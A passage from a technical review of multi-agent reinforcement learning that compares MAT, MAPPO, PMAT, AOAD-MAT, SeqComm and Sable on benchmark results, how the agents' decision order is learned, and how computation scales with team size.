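StarCraft and football both pit the learning team against opponents with fixed behaviour. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that researchers may have fitted their methods too closely to these two benchmarks. They therefore tested 11 methods on tasks without opponents, such as cooking, gathering food and moving shelves. These include MAT-Dec but not MAT, so the results show how MAT's encoder performs as a critic for agents that choose in parallel, but don't directly test sequential choice.

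MAT-Dec scored higher than MAPPO in five of the 21 tasks, lower in 15 and the same in one, where both scored zero. The differences were often extreme:

| Task | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic Warehouse, smallest layout, 2 robots, few requests | 6.00 | 2.91 |
| Robotic Warehouse, smallest layout, 4 robots, few requests | 27.85 | 17.1 |
| Robotic Warehouse, next larger layout, 4 robots, few requests | 0.00 | 4.14 |
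| Level-Based Foraging, 5 agents on a 20×20 grid | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Cooperative Pong | 200.00 | 13.22 |
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen | 0.00 | 280.00 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −2,931 | −494 |

In Level-Based Foraging, agents must stand next to a food item together to collect it, and the maximum score is 1. In Cooperative Pong, two paddles keep a ball in play. In Overcooked, agents prepare and deliver soup. In Pressure Plate, an agent must stand on a plate to open a door for the others.

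MAT-Dec's warehouse scores varied widely between training runs. Its average was 6.00 with two robots, with a stated uncertainty of 8.49, and 27.85 with four robots in the same layout, with an uncertainty of 19.71. Spreads this wide suggest that in some runs the robots learned to deliver shelves regularly, while in others they learned almost nothing. MAPPO's uncertainties in the two tasks were smaller, at 0.82 and 5.31.

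Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that MAT-Dec does poorly when a task requires efficient exploration and closely synchronised actions, as in foraging and cooking. However, they did little tuning, using the settings MAT-Dec's developers recommend for difficult tasks and, for MAPPO, the defaults of a code library built for several of these benchmarks. Their MAPPO agents also had a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations. MAT-Dec's actors have no such memory, and in most of these tasks the agents observe only part of the scene.

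MAT-Dec also took longer to train than MAPPO. It needed between 1.7 and 2.1 times as long on five of the six groups of tasks, and about as long on the sixth, which used images as observations.

These results make it less likely that MAT's encoder improves team performance simply by being a better critic. When the full MAT beats MAPPO, the reason may be that its decoder receives the other agents' observations and actions.

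### MAT and MAPPO on 45 tasks

Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest comparison here of the full MAT with MAPPO. Their paper, *Sable*, presents a network similar to MAT with a memory for earlier time steps. They had proposed neither MAT nor MAPPO, so they had no obvious reason to favour either. They tuned each method separately for every task, with 40 trials per task, and then trained it ten times for 20 million time steps.

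They also included IPPO, or independent PPO, in which each agent's critic sees only that agent's own observation. IPPO thus has no central information even during training. To combine tasks with different scoring rules, Mahjoub and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the middle half of them:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
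| Robotic Warehouse | 15 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| SMAX, a rewritten version of SMAC | 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MABrax, simulated robots | 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Connector, a routing puzzle | 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Covering landmarks | 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

MAT scores higher than MAPPO in two of the six task groups and lower in the other four. The two groups where it leads contain 26 of the 45 tasks, so MAT would look better in a count of individual tasks than in a count of groups. Nearly every method solves nearly all of the foraging tasks.

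### The warehouse, where MAT does best

Mahjoub and colleagues separately evaluated the best policy from each training run, a measure they call the absolute metric. By this measure, MAT delivered more shelves than MAPPO in 13 of the 15 warehouse tasks. In nine of those 13, the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The difference was especially large with eight robots in a large warehouse, where MAT delivered 14.7 shelves per episode and MAPPO delivered 8.4. When fewer shelves were requested, MAT delivered 9.1 and MAPPO delivered 3.4.

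This fits the example of the crossing, where MAT's controller receives the observations of robots that cannot see each other. A collision between two robots also has worse consequences in this version of the simulator, because it ends the episode instead of just cancelling their moves. Pooling the observations and linking the actions should both help to avoid collisions, but the test does not separate their effects.

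How large MAT's lead appears depends on the way one summarises a training run. For four robots in the smallest warehouse, the final version of the paper gives these numbers of deliveries:

| Measure | MAT | MAPPO | MAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole of training | 22.93 | 16.15 | 42% |
| End of training | 28.31 | 26.60 | 6% |
| Absolute metric | 28.19 | 26.29 | 7% |
| Highest score at any point in training | 30.69 | 30.98 | −1% |

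Learning quickly raises a method's average score over the whole of training. MAT learned this task faster, but MAPPO had almost caught up by the end. Someone who trains a team once and then uses it for a long time would care more about the 7% gap between the finished policies than the 42% gap averaged over training. The main results table in the first version of the paper gave 25.69 for MAT and 17.36 for MAPPO, which suggests a much larger difference between the finished policies than the absolute metric does.

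With two robots and few requests in the same warehouse, MAPPO is slightly ahead on all four measures. By the absolute metric, MAPPO delivered 13.60 shelves and MAT delivered 13.44, a difference well within the uncertainty. In the first version, the figures were 11.40 and 9.40.

Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, MAPPO delivered only 2.91 shelves in this two-robot task, although it trained for 40 million time steps instead of 20 million. MAPPO's score differed more between the two benchmarks than MAPPO's and MAT's scores differed from each other in either version of the *Sable* paper. The two groups used different simulator versions and different code, and only Mahjoub and colleagues tuned MAPPO for each task.

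### Robots and routing, where MAPPO does better

MAPPO scored higher than MAT on the absolute metric in all five MABrax tasks, which use simulated robots. The difference was small for a hopping robot (1,934 to 1,901) but large for a two-legged walker (2,483 to 1,177). Wen and colleagues had found the opposite on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the robots among agents in the same way but simulates the physics with different software.

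The change of software and the separate tuning for each task might each explain part of this reversal, but MAT's advantage on robots in the original tests did not carry over to a closely related benchmark. Two methods that, unlike PPO, can reuse older data did far better than either, with rescaled scores of 0.80 and 0.82. They made about 15 times as many network updates for the same amount of experience. On these robots, the training method mattered more than whether the agents' actions were linked.

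Connector seems a natural fit for sequential choice. Each agent has to draw a path across a grid to its own target, and no agent can cross a path once it has been drawn. An agent that knows where its neighbours are about to go could avoid cutting them off. But MAT fell behind as the team grew:

| Agents | Grid | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5×5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 7×7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
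| 10 | 10×10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 15×15 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

With 23 agents, MAT was also well behind at the end of training, scoring −0.14 to MAPPO's 0.21. Given the same inputs, a sequential policy can represent everything that parallel heads can, so MAT must have had trouble learning a good policy rather than representing one. Its network has to find the relevant neighbours among 22 teammates, while an IPPO agent receives only a small square around itself and the location of its target.

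Two of the foraging tasks are a small test of whether pooling information helps. Both have three agents on a 10×10 grid. When the agents could see the whole grid, MAT scored 0.99 and MAPPO scored 1.00. When they could see only the cells within two steps, where pooling should help more, MAT scored 0.97 and MAPPO again scored 1.00. Central information therefore does not always raise the reward, even when the agents' own views are incomplete.

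### StarCraft again, with varied battles

SMAX reproduces the SMAC battles without the StarCraft II game engine, which makes it much faster to run. Half of the reward comes from damaging enemies and half from winning, and a perfect score is 2, so the scores are not comparable with SMAC's win rates. Three of the tasks follow SMACv2, a successor to SMAC that varies the types of units and their starting positions between battles so that a team cannot succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of actions.

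| Battle | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 1.93 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 1.86 | 1.28 | 1.89 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| SMACv2 style, 5 units | 1.77 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| SMACv2 style, 10 units | 1.62 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| SMACv2 style, 20 units | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.07 |

In the first two battles, where MAT had led by more than 10 points in the original tests, all three methods now score almost perfectly. MAT's largest leads over MAPPO are in 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, but these leads are not good evidence for sequential choice. IPPO scored even higher than MAT in both, although its agents neither share observations nor see one another's choices. Since IPPO also has parallel heads, MAPPO must have done badly there for some other reason.

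The varied battles are harder for all three methods, so their scores have more room to differ. MAT scores higher than MAPPO with 5 and 20 units and lower with 10. The confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three cases, but team size does not easily explain the pattern. With 20 units, the order also depends on the measure, since MAPPO scored 1.53 at the end of training and MAT scored 1.49. Both score far higher than IPPO in that battle, which suggests that a critic with team-wide information helps in large, varied battles.

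### Memory and network details can matter more

Some of the differences in these tables may have little to do with teamwork. Mahjoub and colleagues replaced two standard components of MAT's network, the layers that rescale its internal numbers and the small networks that follow the attention step, and tested the modified version on two warehouse tasks and two SMAX tasks. It learned slightly faster and delivered slightly more shelves in the warehouse tasks. In SMAX, it learned much faster but reached about the same final score.

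Memory had a much larger effect in the warehouse. With four robots in the smallest layout, Sable delivered 43.6 shelves by the absolute metric, 15.4 more than MAT, while MAT delivered 1.9 more than MAPPO. When Mahjoub and colleagues removed Sable's memory, it did about as well as the original MAT, although it still generated the actions in sequence. Pooling the robots' observations and linking their actions cannot replace a record of things that none of them can see any longer.

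## Does it matter which agent decides first?

In principle, the order makes no difference as long as each agent can use the joint observation when it chooses. The chain rule factorises any joint policy in any order, so a policy that starts with the west robot can have the same action probabilities as one that starts with the east robot. In practice, the order can change what a team learns, so *PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025) extend MAT to learn the decision order along with the actions. Their StarCraft results range from about 4 percentage points below plain MAT to 10 above it, and longer training might remove much of the largest gain.

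### Where the equivalence breaks down

When each agent receives only its own observation and the earlier actions, as in the sequential policies of Fu and colleagues, the order determines which agents can learn from the others' actions. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random, only agent 1 can see it, and the team earns 1 if both agents choose the action that matches the colour. If agent 1 decides first, agent 2 can copy it and the team always earns 1. If agent 2 decides first, it has to guess, and the team earns 0.5 on average. MAT's decoder has information from both agents, so either order can earn 1.

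The form of the network's output can also favour one order. For continuous actions, MAT draws each number from a normal distribution. Suppose a good joint policy varies agent 1's torque x around zero and always gives agent 2 the torque x². If agent 1 decides first, the decoder can represent this policy almost exactly. If agent 2 decides first, agent 1's torque must be either the positive or the negative square root of agent 2's, and a normal distribution cannot represent that choice because it has only one peak.

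A third difference appears when the program takes the most probable action at each step instead of sampling. Suppose west drives alone through the crossing with probability 0.40, north with 0.35 and east with 0.25. If west decides first, waiting has probability 0.60, so west waits and north then drives. If north decides first, it also waits, and west drives. Only the second order gives the most probable joint action, although the joint policy is the same.

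The effect on learning is probably the most important, because an early agent's choice looks good or bad depending on how well the later agents respond at that point in training. In the two-agent game from earlier, the team earns 100 if both agents choose B but loses 100 if only agent 1 does. If each agent's reply is still random, the first agent faces these expected rewards:

| First to decide | Reward for A | Reward for B | Result if both choose greedily |
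|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Both choose A, reward 1 |
| Agent 2 | −49.5 | 50 | Both choose B, reward 100 |

B is safe for agent 2 because the team loses nothing even if agent 1 gives its worst reply, but B is risky for agent 1 until agent 2 has learned to answer it with B. A team in this game should therefore let agent 2 decide first.

### An experiment in which only one order works

In *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) observed this effect in training. They trained two agents, A and B, on a one-step game with several local optima and ran each method ten times. The agents reached the best joint action when A decided first. When B decided first, or when the agents chose independently, they tended to settle on a worse one. B's part of the best joint action earned little when A replied arbitrarily, so B learned to avoid it.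 A version that learned the order during training did better than either deciding B first or choosing independently.

They also prove that each update improves the team's return whatever the order, if the updates are exact. The proof does not imply that every order leads to the same final policy. In practice, an agent can stop trying a good action before the others have learned to respond to it, and the order affects how likely that is.

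The full SeqComm method chooses a new order at each time step by comparing the return each agent predicts from going first. In one task, agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. SeqComm let an agent far from all the landmarks decide first, and the better-placed agents then adjusted to its choice. If a nearby agent had gone first and taken the closest landmark, the distant agent would have had to travel further.

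Ding, Su and colleagues compared SeqComm with two versions that differed only in the order in which agents decide. One kept the same order throughout each episode, and the other used a random order at every time step. SeqComm did better than both in three simple movement tasks and four StarCraft battles, with five training runs each. The researchers had made the battles harder by reducing the units' sight range from 9 to 2.

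In a further test, they trained SeqComm with five agents and then changed the size of the team, while the fixed-order version trained directly on each new size:

| Task | SeqComm | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | −0.76 ± 0.08 | −0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Landmarks, 7 agents | −1.57 ± 0.10 | −1.79 ± 0.15 |
| Catching prey, 7 agents | −1.31 ± 0.60 | −1.89 ± 0.45 |

SeqComm scored higher in all three tasks even though it had not trained on these team sizes. The gap is clearest for seven agents and landmarks. In the other two tasks, it is no larger than the spread of the results.

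### Should the shooter or the passer decide first?

Hu and colleagues motivate their method with an example from Google Research Football. A player named Johnson has the ball, and a teammate named Turing is in a good position to score. Turing decides first and chooses to shoot. Johnson can then take that choice into account, and passes the ball. They argue that no fixed order suits the whole game because possession changes constantly.

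The simulator receives both actions in the same time step, before Turing has the ball, so the "shot" can only signal what Turing intends to do next. Johnson's decision can also draw on Turing's position directly, because MAT's encoder combines the observations of all players. The order would help in this scene if the network learns the pass more easily from Turing's action than from Turing's position. This is plausible, but the example does not test it.

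They also compare trained teams in the scenario with three attackers, one defender and a goalkeeper. According to their text, MAT's player with the ball tries to dribble past the defender, while PMAT's player waits and passes to a teammate with a clear view of the goal. A figure caption in the paper swaps the two behaviours. Such passing does not require a learned order, since the teams that Fu and colleagues trained with random orders also passed the ball in this scenario.

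### Decision order, update order and listing order

Papers on these methods use the word "order" for three different things:

- The decision order determines which agents can respond to which actions within a time step. PMAT, AOAD-MAT and SeqComm all choose this order.
- The update order determines whose policy changes first during training. HAPPO draws it at random, and a related method called A2PO picks it with a partly greedy rule. MAT has no update order because it updates all agents together.
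- The listing order is the order of the observations in the network's input. MAT's encoder has no position codes and no mask, so if two robots' observations swap places in the list, their encodings simply swap places too.

In MAT, the first encoded observation goes to the first slot of the decoder, the second to the second slot, and so on, so agents decide in the order they are listed. PMAT and AOAD-MAT separate these two orders by rearranging the encoded observations.

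The theory behind MAT calls for a new random agent order in every round of training, but OpenRL's version uses the same order throughout. Takayama and Fujita also describe MAT's order as fixed, and Hu and colleagues built a separate version, rMAT, to test random orders.

Anyone who shuffles the agents has to use the same order in the update as when generating the actions. In the earlier example at the crossing, west decided first and waited with probability 0.60. Given that north drives and east waits, the probability that west waits is 0.91. If the update moved west to the end of the order, PPO would divide 0.91 by 0.60 and get a ratio of 1.52, even though the policy had not changed.

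### How PMAT draws an order

PMAT, the Prioritized Multi-Agent Transformer, adds a small scoring network between MAT's encoder and decoder. Each time step goes like this:

1. The encoder processes the observations as in MAT.
2. The scoring network turns each encoded observation into a number zᵢ, the agent's score.
3. The program draws a decision order at random, in such a way that agents with high scores tend to come early.
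4. It arranges the encoded observations in this order, and the decoder generates the actions one by one.

Sorting the agents by score would be simpler, but it would make the network hard to train. A small change in a score usually leaves the sorted order unchanged, so the network gets no gradient. But when two scores are almost equal, a tiny change can reverse their order.

Plackett-Luce sampling, a model that statisticians have also used for horse races, avoids both problems. It works like a raffle in which agent i holds exp(zᵢ) tickets. The first winner decides first and leaves the raffle, the remaining agents draw again for second place, and so on. If σ(i) is the agent in place i, the probability of a complete order σ is

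P(σ | z) = ∏ᵢ exp(z_σ(i)) / [ exp(z_σ(i)) + exp(z_σ(i+1)) + … + exp(z_σ(n)) ]

Suppose the scores at the crossing are 0 for west, 1.10 for north and 0.69 for east, which gives them about 1, 3 and 2 tickets. North wins the first draw with probability 3/6. East then wins against west with probability 2/3, so the order north, east, west has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other orders follow in the same way:

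| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| North, east, west | 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.333 |
| East, north, west | 2/6 × 3/4 | 0.250 |
| North, west, east | 3/6 × 1/3 | 0.167 |
| West, north, east | 1/6 × 3/5 | 0.100 |
| East, west, north | 2/6 × 1/4 | 0.083 |
| West, east, north | 1/6 × 2/5 | 0.067 |

A small change in any score now shifts these probabilities slightly, which gives the network a gradient to learn from.

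The scoring network learns from the same joint advantage as the actions. Its loss is PPO's clipped objective, with r as the ratio between the new and old probability of the order drawn:

L_rank = −1/T · Σₜ min( rₜ Âₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

Suppose the program draws the order north, east, west, and the joint action has an advantage of +0.10. The derivative of log P is +0.5 with respect to north's score, 0 for east's and −0.5 for west's, so the update raises north's score, lowers west's and leaves east's unchanged. With ε = 0.05, this sample stops contributing to the gradient once the order's probability has risen from 0.333 to 0.35. A negative advantage would move the scores in the opposite direction.

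Like the individual actions, the order gets credit or blame for results it did not cause. These errors average out over many samples but make single updates noisy. During testing, PMAT stops drawing the order at random and has the agents decide from highest score to lowest.

### How AOAD-MAT picks the next agent

AOAD-MAT chooses the order of the agents while it generates their actions, except for the first agent, which its designer fixes in advance. For each agent in turn, the decoder outputs two sets of probabilities, one for the agent's action and one for which agent decides next.

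If the north robot decides first at the crossing, the decoder gives probabilities for driving and waiting, and for choosing the west or east robot to decide next. The program picks an action and the next robot, then moves that robot's encoded observation to the next slot. When all the robots have decided, the program restores the original order of the list and sends the joint action.

PMAT draws the complete order before it generates any action. In AOAD-MAT, earlier actions can influence the rest of the order, but only with four or more agents. The program chooses the next agent from the same information it uses to generate the current agent's action, so the choice cannot depend on that action. With three robots, the program picks the second robot before it uses north's action, and only one robot is left for third place, so the order cannot depend on any action.

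During training, AOAD-MAT multiplies the probability ratio of the action by the probability ratio of the choice of next agent, then clips the product. If the clipping limit is 1.05 and an update raises the probability of north's action from 0.70 to 0.72 and the probability of choosing east next from 0.50 to 0.52, the ratios are 1.029 and 1.040. Both are within the limit, but their product is 1.070, so it is clipped.

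Takayama and Fujita also tried two separate terms with adjustable weights, but the product worked better. Giving the order term more weight made the network more certain about the order but led to the lowest reward of all the versions, so a settled order is not useful by itself.

In *Sequential Cooperative Action Generation in Multi-Agent Systems Considering Action Decision Priorities*, Yamashita, Komatsu and colleagues similarly combine a network that determines the agents' order with a Transformer that generates their actions.

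### PMAT's gains over MAT

Hu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds. They report win rates for StarCraft and average scores for football:

| Task | PMAT | MAT | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m: 10 marines against 11 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| MMM2: 10 mixed units against 12 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 58.8% |
| Football, pass and shoot | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Football, easy counter-attack | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.588 |

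PMAT also scored higher than MAT with a simulated four-legged robot, in versions with four and eight agents. Its gains over MAT were largest in MMM2 and the counter-attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that order matters more when the agents have different abilities or roles, as in MMM2. Two battles are too few to establish this, especially since MAT was already within 2.5 points of the maximum score in the battle with identical marines.

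PMAT's 10-point lead in MMM2 may partly reflect the length of the StarCraft training runs, which lasted five million time steps. In *MAT Rebuttal*, MAT's developers report that plain MAT won the same battle 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for PMAT. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues had corrected a fault in the simulator's reward. Still, PMAT may have learned this battle faster without reaching a better final policy.

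Three runs are also few for this battle. MAT's developers found that one unlucky seed had lowered MAPPO's average in MMM2 from 90.2% to 81.8%. Hu and colleagues report medians for StarCraft, which reduces the influence of a single bad run but does not remove it. They also set the weight of PMAT's ranking loss separately for each task, at values from 0.0001 to 0.1, and MAT has no such setting to adjust.

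The comparison with rMAT is more informative, because rMAT also changes the order but does not learn it. PMAT did better than both MAT and rMAT in every task shown. rMAT's results varied widely between runs in some tasks, including the counter-attack. Changing the order is therefore not enough to explain PMAT's lead.

### AOAD-MAT's gains over MAT

Takayama and Fujita trained each method five times. They included MAT-adjust, a version of MAT with a smaller clipping range and a different number of passes over each batch. In StarCraft, nearly all the methods won 100% of their games at their best, so the researchers also averaged the win rates over the best evaluations of each method. For the best half, the averages were:

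| Battle | AOAD-MAT | MAT-adjust | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| MMM2 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 95.3 | 93.1 | 99.2 |

They state that AOAD-MAT consistently performs best, but by this measure it leads in only two of the four battles. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, plain MAT is 3.9 points ahead, even though the team contains two types of unit. In MMM2, AOAD-MAT leads MAT by 0.6 points, and MAT scores far higher than the 75.0% it reached in PMAT's tests. Plain MAT also learned faster.

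The gain is larger on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with one agent for each of its six joints. After 100 million time steps, AOAD-MAT scored 13,686, MAT-adjust 12,778 and MAT 11,970. AOAD-MAT scored 14% higher than MAT, but MAT-adjust, which changes only MAT's training settings, closed nearly half of that gap. The remaining 908 points are less than the standard deviation of either AOAD-MAT (1,286) or MAT-adjust (1,090).

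On the same robot, Takayama and Fujita compared the learned order with four simpler ones: ascending agent numbers, descending agent numbers, a random order for each episode, and a random order for each time step. The learned order did best, and fixed orders did slightly better than random ones. Descending order, which runs from the rear foot to the front, consistently beat ascending order, so reversing the order can improve the result without an extra network.

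AOAD-MAT pulled clearly ahead only after about 80 million steps, around when its predicted order settled down. Its designer still has to choose the first agent. In the two battles with identical units, 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, starting with a unit in the centre of the group or surrounded by others gave steadier win rates. In MMM2, the starting position was less closely related to how steady the win rate was.

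### Choosing an order in multi-robot planning

Bhattacharya and colleagues faced the same question in their planner for repair robots. The base policy that the planner assumes for the other robots affects how good the first robot's options look. Similarly, an early agent in MAT depends on what the later agents have learned so far.

Their order-optimised version plans for every robot as if it were first in line, and gives first place to the robot with the lowest predicted cost. It then fills each later place in the same way from the remaining robots. With m robots, this takes m(m + 1)/2 planning steps instead of m, or 55 instead of 10 for ten robots.

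They call the improvement over a fixed order "modest, but significant and consistent". In their results for four robots, the base policy has an average cost of 3,277. Planning in a fixed order reduces it to 1,925, and searching over all joint actions, which does not depend on any order, reduces it to 1,879. Optimising the order gives a cost between the last two, so it improves on the fixed order by less than 46, or about 2.4% of the fixed-order cost.

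### Does learning the order add n! possibilities?

Ten agents can decide in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. PMAT learns an order without trying them all, which Hu and colleagues agree would be impractical. Trying them all would also add a huge search to a method meant to avoid one. PMAT instead computes ten scores, and the work needed for their gradient grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

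This saving limits which mixtures of orders PMAT can use during training. For example, PMAT cannot keep east in second place while west and north take turns going first. If west and north have equal scores, a high score for east often puts it first, and a low score usually puts it last. This limit does not apply in testing, because PMAT then uses a single order in each situation, and the scores can produce any order.

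The objection is more serious for the decoder. With a fixed order, each agent always decides after the same teammates, so a team of ten has ten cases to learn. If the order can vary freely, each agent may have to decide after any subset of the other nine. That gives 2⁹ = 512 cases per agent and 5,120 for the team. This is far fewer than the 10! possible orders, because the best response depends on what the earlier agents chose, not the order in which they chose it. It is still many more than ten, which may be one reason random orders did worse than fixed ones on HalfCheetah.

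As a learned order stabilizes, this burden shrinks because the decoder has fewer orders to handle. But early in training, the decoder must handle many orders while the scoring network has little reliable information about which are good. This may explain why PMAT was slightly behind MAT at that stage in football. Ding, Su and colleagues add that learning an order directly requires another central policy while the system runs. That is a drawback for agents that act on their own, but MAT already needs a central controller.

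## How do time and memory grow with the number of agents?

MAT generates the agents' actions one at a time, so the time it needs to choose a joint action grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. Parallel heads need only one pass through the network, whatever the size of the team. MAT's attention also compares every agent with every other, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the team size. Two later designs, Sable and Multi-Agent Mamba, avoid this quadratic growth but still generate the actions one after another.

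### The count for 10, 100 and 1,000 agents

MAT's encoder runs once per time step and computes an attention score for every ordered pair of agents, so n agents require n² scores. The decoder then runs n times. In the pseudocode from Wen and colleagues, each run takes the whole list of earlier actions as input again. The i-th run needs i(i + 1)/2 scores after masking, and all n runs together need n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6.

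Caching avoids most of this repetition. The causal mask prevents later actions from affecting earlier items, so the key and value vectors for west's action stay the same when the program adds north's action to the list. If the program stores these vectors, each run compares only the newest item with the list, and the total number of comparisons falls to n(n + 1)/2.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
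|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in a row, parallel heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder runs in a row, MAT | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Encoder scores | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decoder scores without a cache | 220 | 171,700 | 167,167,000 |
| Decoder scores with a cache | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 |

The scores are for one attention operation. Each decoder block has two, which doubles both decoder rows.

With 1,000 agents, caching reduces the number of attention scores the decoder computes by a factor of 334. It doesn't reduce the encoder's work, because the encoder processes each joint observation only once. The decoder must still run 1,000 times in sequence, because the program cannot cache results for an action it has not drawn yet.

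Suppose each decoder run takes 0.2 milliseconds. Ten agents then need 2 milliseconds, and 1,000 agents need 0.2 seconds. A controller that sends commands 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each joint action, so it could handle just under 100 agents, because the encoder also uses some of that time. Extra processors would not help much, since each run needs the result of the previous one.

For small teams, the quadratic part of the computation hardly matters. With vectors of length 64, the learned layers of an encoder block take about 24,600 multiplications per agent, and attention adds 128 for each agent that agent is compared with. With ten agents, the comparisons add only about 5% to the work. They start to take more multiplications than the learned layers at about 192 agents.

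Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that MAT has "only linear time complexity". This refers to the number of options in the search for a good joint action, which is 50 for ten agents with five actions each, and not to the network's running time.

### Memory during training

During training, MAT computes all the action probabilities for an update in one pass instead of running the decoder n times in sequence. But it needs memory for the attention weights, which a standard implementation keeps until it has calculated the gradients.

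With the StarCraft batch of 3,200 joint decisions and four bytes per weight, one attention operation takes up:

- 1.3 megabytes for 10 agents
- 128 megabytes for 100 agents
- 12.8 gigabytes for 1,000 agents.

MAT has three such operations even with one encoder block and one decoder block, so 1,000 agents would need about 38 gigabytes for these weights alone. A program can reduce this memory, but not the number of comparisons, by processing the batch in smaller portions or by calculating the weights in blocks without storing the full table.

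### What MAT's timing comparison with HAPPO measures

Wen and colleagues compared how long MAT and HAPPO took to train for 10 million environment steps with teams of different sizes. They found that MAT trained faster, especially with many agents.

In the battle of 27 marines against 30, HAPPO and MAT both go through each training batch five times. HAPPO updates its 27 policies one after another, so it makes 135 updates in sequence, while MAT makes five larger ones.

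HAPPO needs fewer sequential steps than MAT to collect training data. For a batch of 100 time steps, MAT must run its decoder 2,700 times in a row, whereas HAPPO needs only 100 rounds of choices because its agents can all choose at the same time. A trained HAPPO team should therefore act with less delay, even though MAT takes less total time to train.

HAPPO also won almost none of its games in these battles. The comparison is a better guide to how long each method takes to process the same amount of experience than to how long it takes to train a useful team.

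### How retention replaces attention

Sable, from Mahjoub and colleagues, keeps MAT's encoder and decoder but replaces attention with retention, an operation from an earlier language-model design called the Retentive Network. Retention stores a running summary of the sequence. For item s, with query Qₛ, key Kₛ and value Vₛ as row vectors, the program calculates

hₛ = κ hₛ₋₁ + Kₛᵀ Vₛ

outputₛ = Qₛ hₛ

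Here h is the summary, which starts at zero, and κ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Suppose κ = 0.5 and the products KᵀV for three items are the single numbers 4, 2 and 6. The summary is 4 after the first item, 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 after the second and 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8 after the third. The first item contributes 1 of that 8, because its original 4 has been halved twice.

Written out in full, the output is

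outputₛ = Σⱼ≤ₛ κˢ⁻ʲ (Qₛ Kⱼᵀ) Vⱼ

Retention is masked attention without the softmax, with older items scaled down. The softmax compares all of an item's scores with one another, so the program needs every earlier key. Without it, the program can add up the products KⱼᵀVⱼ in advance and multiply the sum by Qₛ later. Retention uses a normalisation step and a nonlinear gate to recover some of the flexibility lost by removing the softmax.

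With vectors of length 64, the summary is a 64 × 64 matrix of 4,096 numbers, no matter how many items it covers. A cache for attention needs 128 numbers per item, 64 for the key and 64 for the value, so the cache is smaller than the summary for fewer than 32 items but takes 128,000 numbers for 1,000 items.

During training, the whole sequence is already available, so the program can calculate all the outputs in parallel:

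Ret = (QKᵀ ⊙ D) V

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices. D contains the decay factors and has zeros for later items. This form again needs a table of all pairs. A third form splits the sequence into chunks, uses the parallel calculation within each chunk, and passes the summary from one chunk to the next. All three forms give the same result.

### Why decay applies across time but not across agents

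Sable's sequence runs over both agents and time steps. With three robots, it contains the west, north and east robots at the first time step, then the same three in the same order at the second, and so on.

Ordinary retention would apply the decay at every item. By the time the program reached east, it would already have multiplied west's contribution by κ², although both belong to the same moment and west's place in the list is arbitrary. In large teams, the memory would also fade almost completely within one time step. With 100 agents and κ = 0.9, each item's contribution would be multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, from one time step to the next.

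Sable's decoder therefore leaves out the decay within a time step:

ĥᵢ = ĥᵢ₋₁ + Kᵢᵀ Vᵢ

After the last agent, the program multiplies the summary by κ once and carries it over to the next time step. When an episode ends, the program resets the summary to zero so that no information passes into the next episode.

The encoder adds all agents' observations to its summary before it calculates any outputs, so each agent's encoding can reflect every agent's current observation, as in MAT. In training, Mahjoub and colleagues get the same behaviour from a modified matrix D, which also stops information from flowing between episodes.

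Sable's training pseudocode shuffles the agents within each time step before an update, but uses old probabilities computed in the order in which the agents acted. As in the earlier west robot example, PPO's ratio can then differ from 1 before the policy has changed. This mismatch might add noise, but Sable still learns well.

Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, adapted Sable's architecture for teams that learn from recorded data.

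### Results on 45 tasks

In the final version of the paper, Mahjoub and colleagues report that Sable significantly outperformed the other methods in 34 of the 45 tasks. MAT came first in three. On the scale from 0 to 1 that they use to combine tasks, the results were:

| Group of tasks | Sable | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic Warehouse | 0.81 | 0.69 (MAT) |
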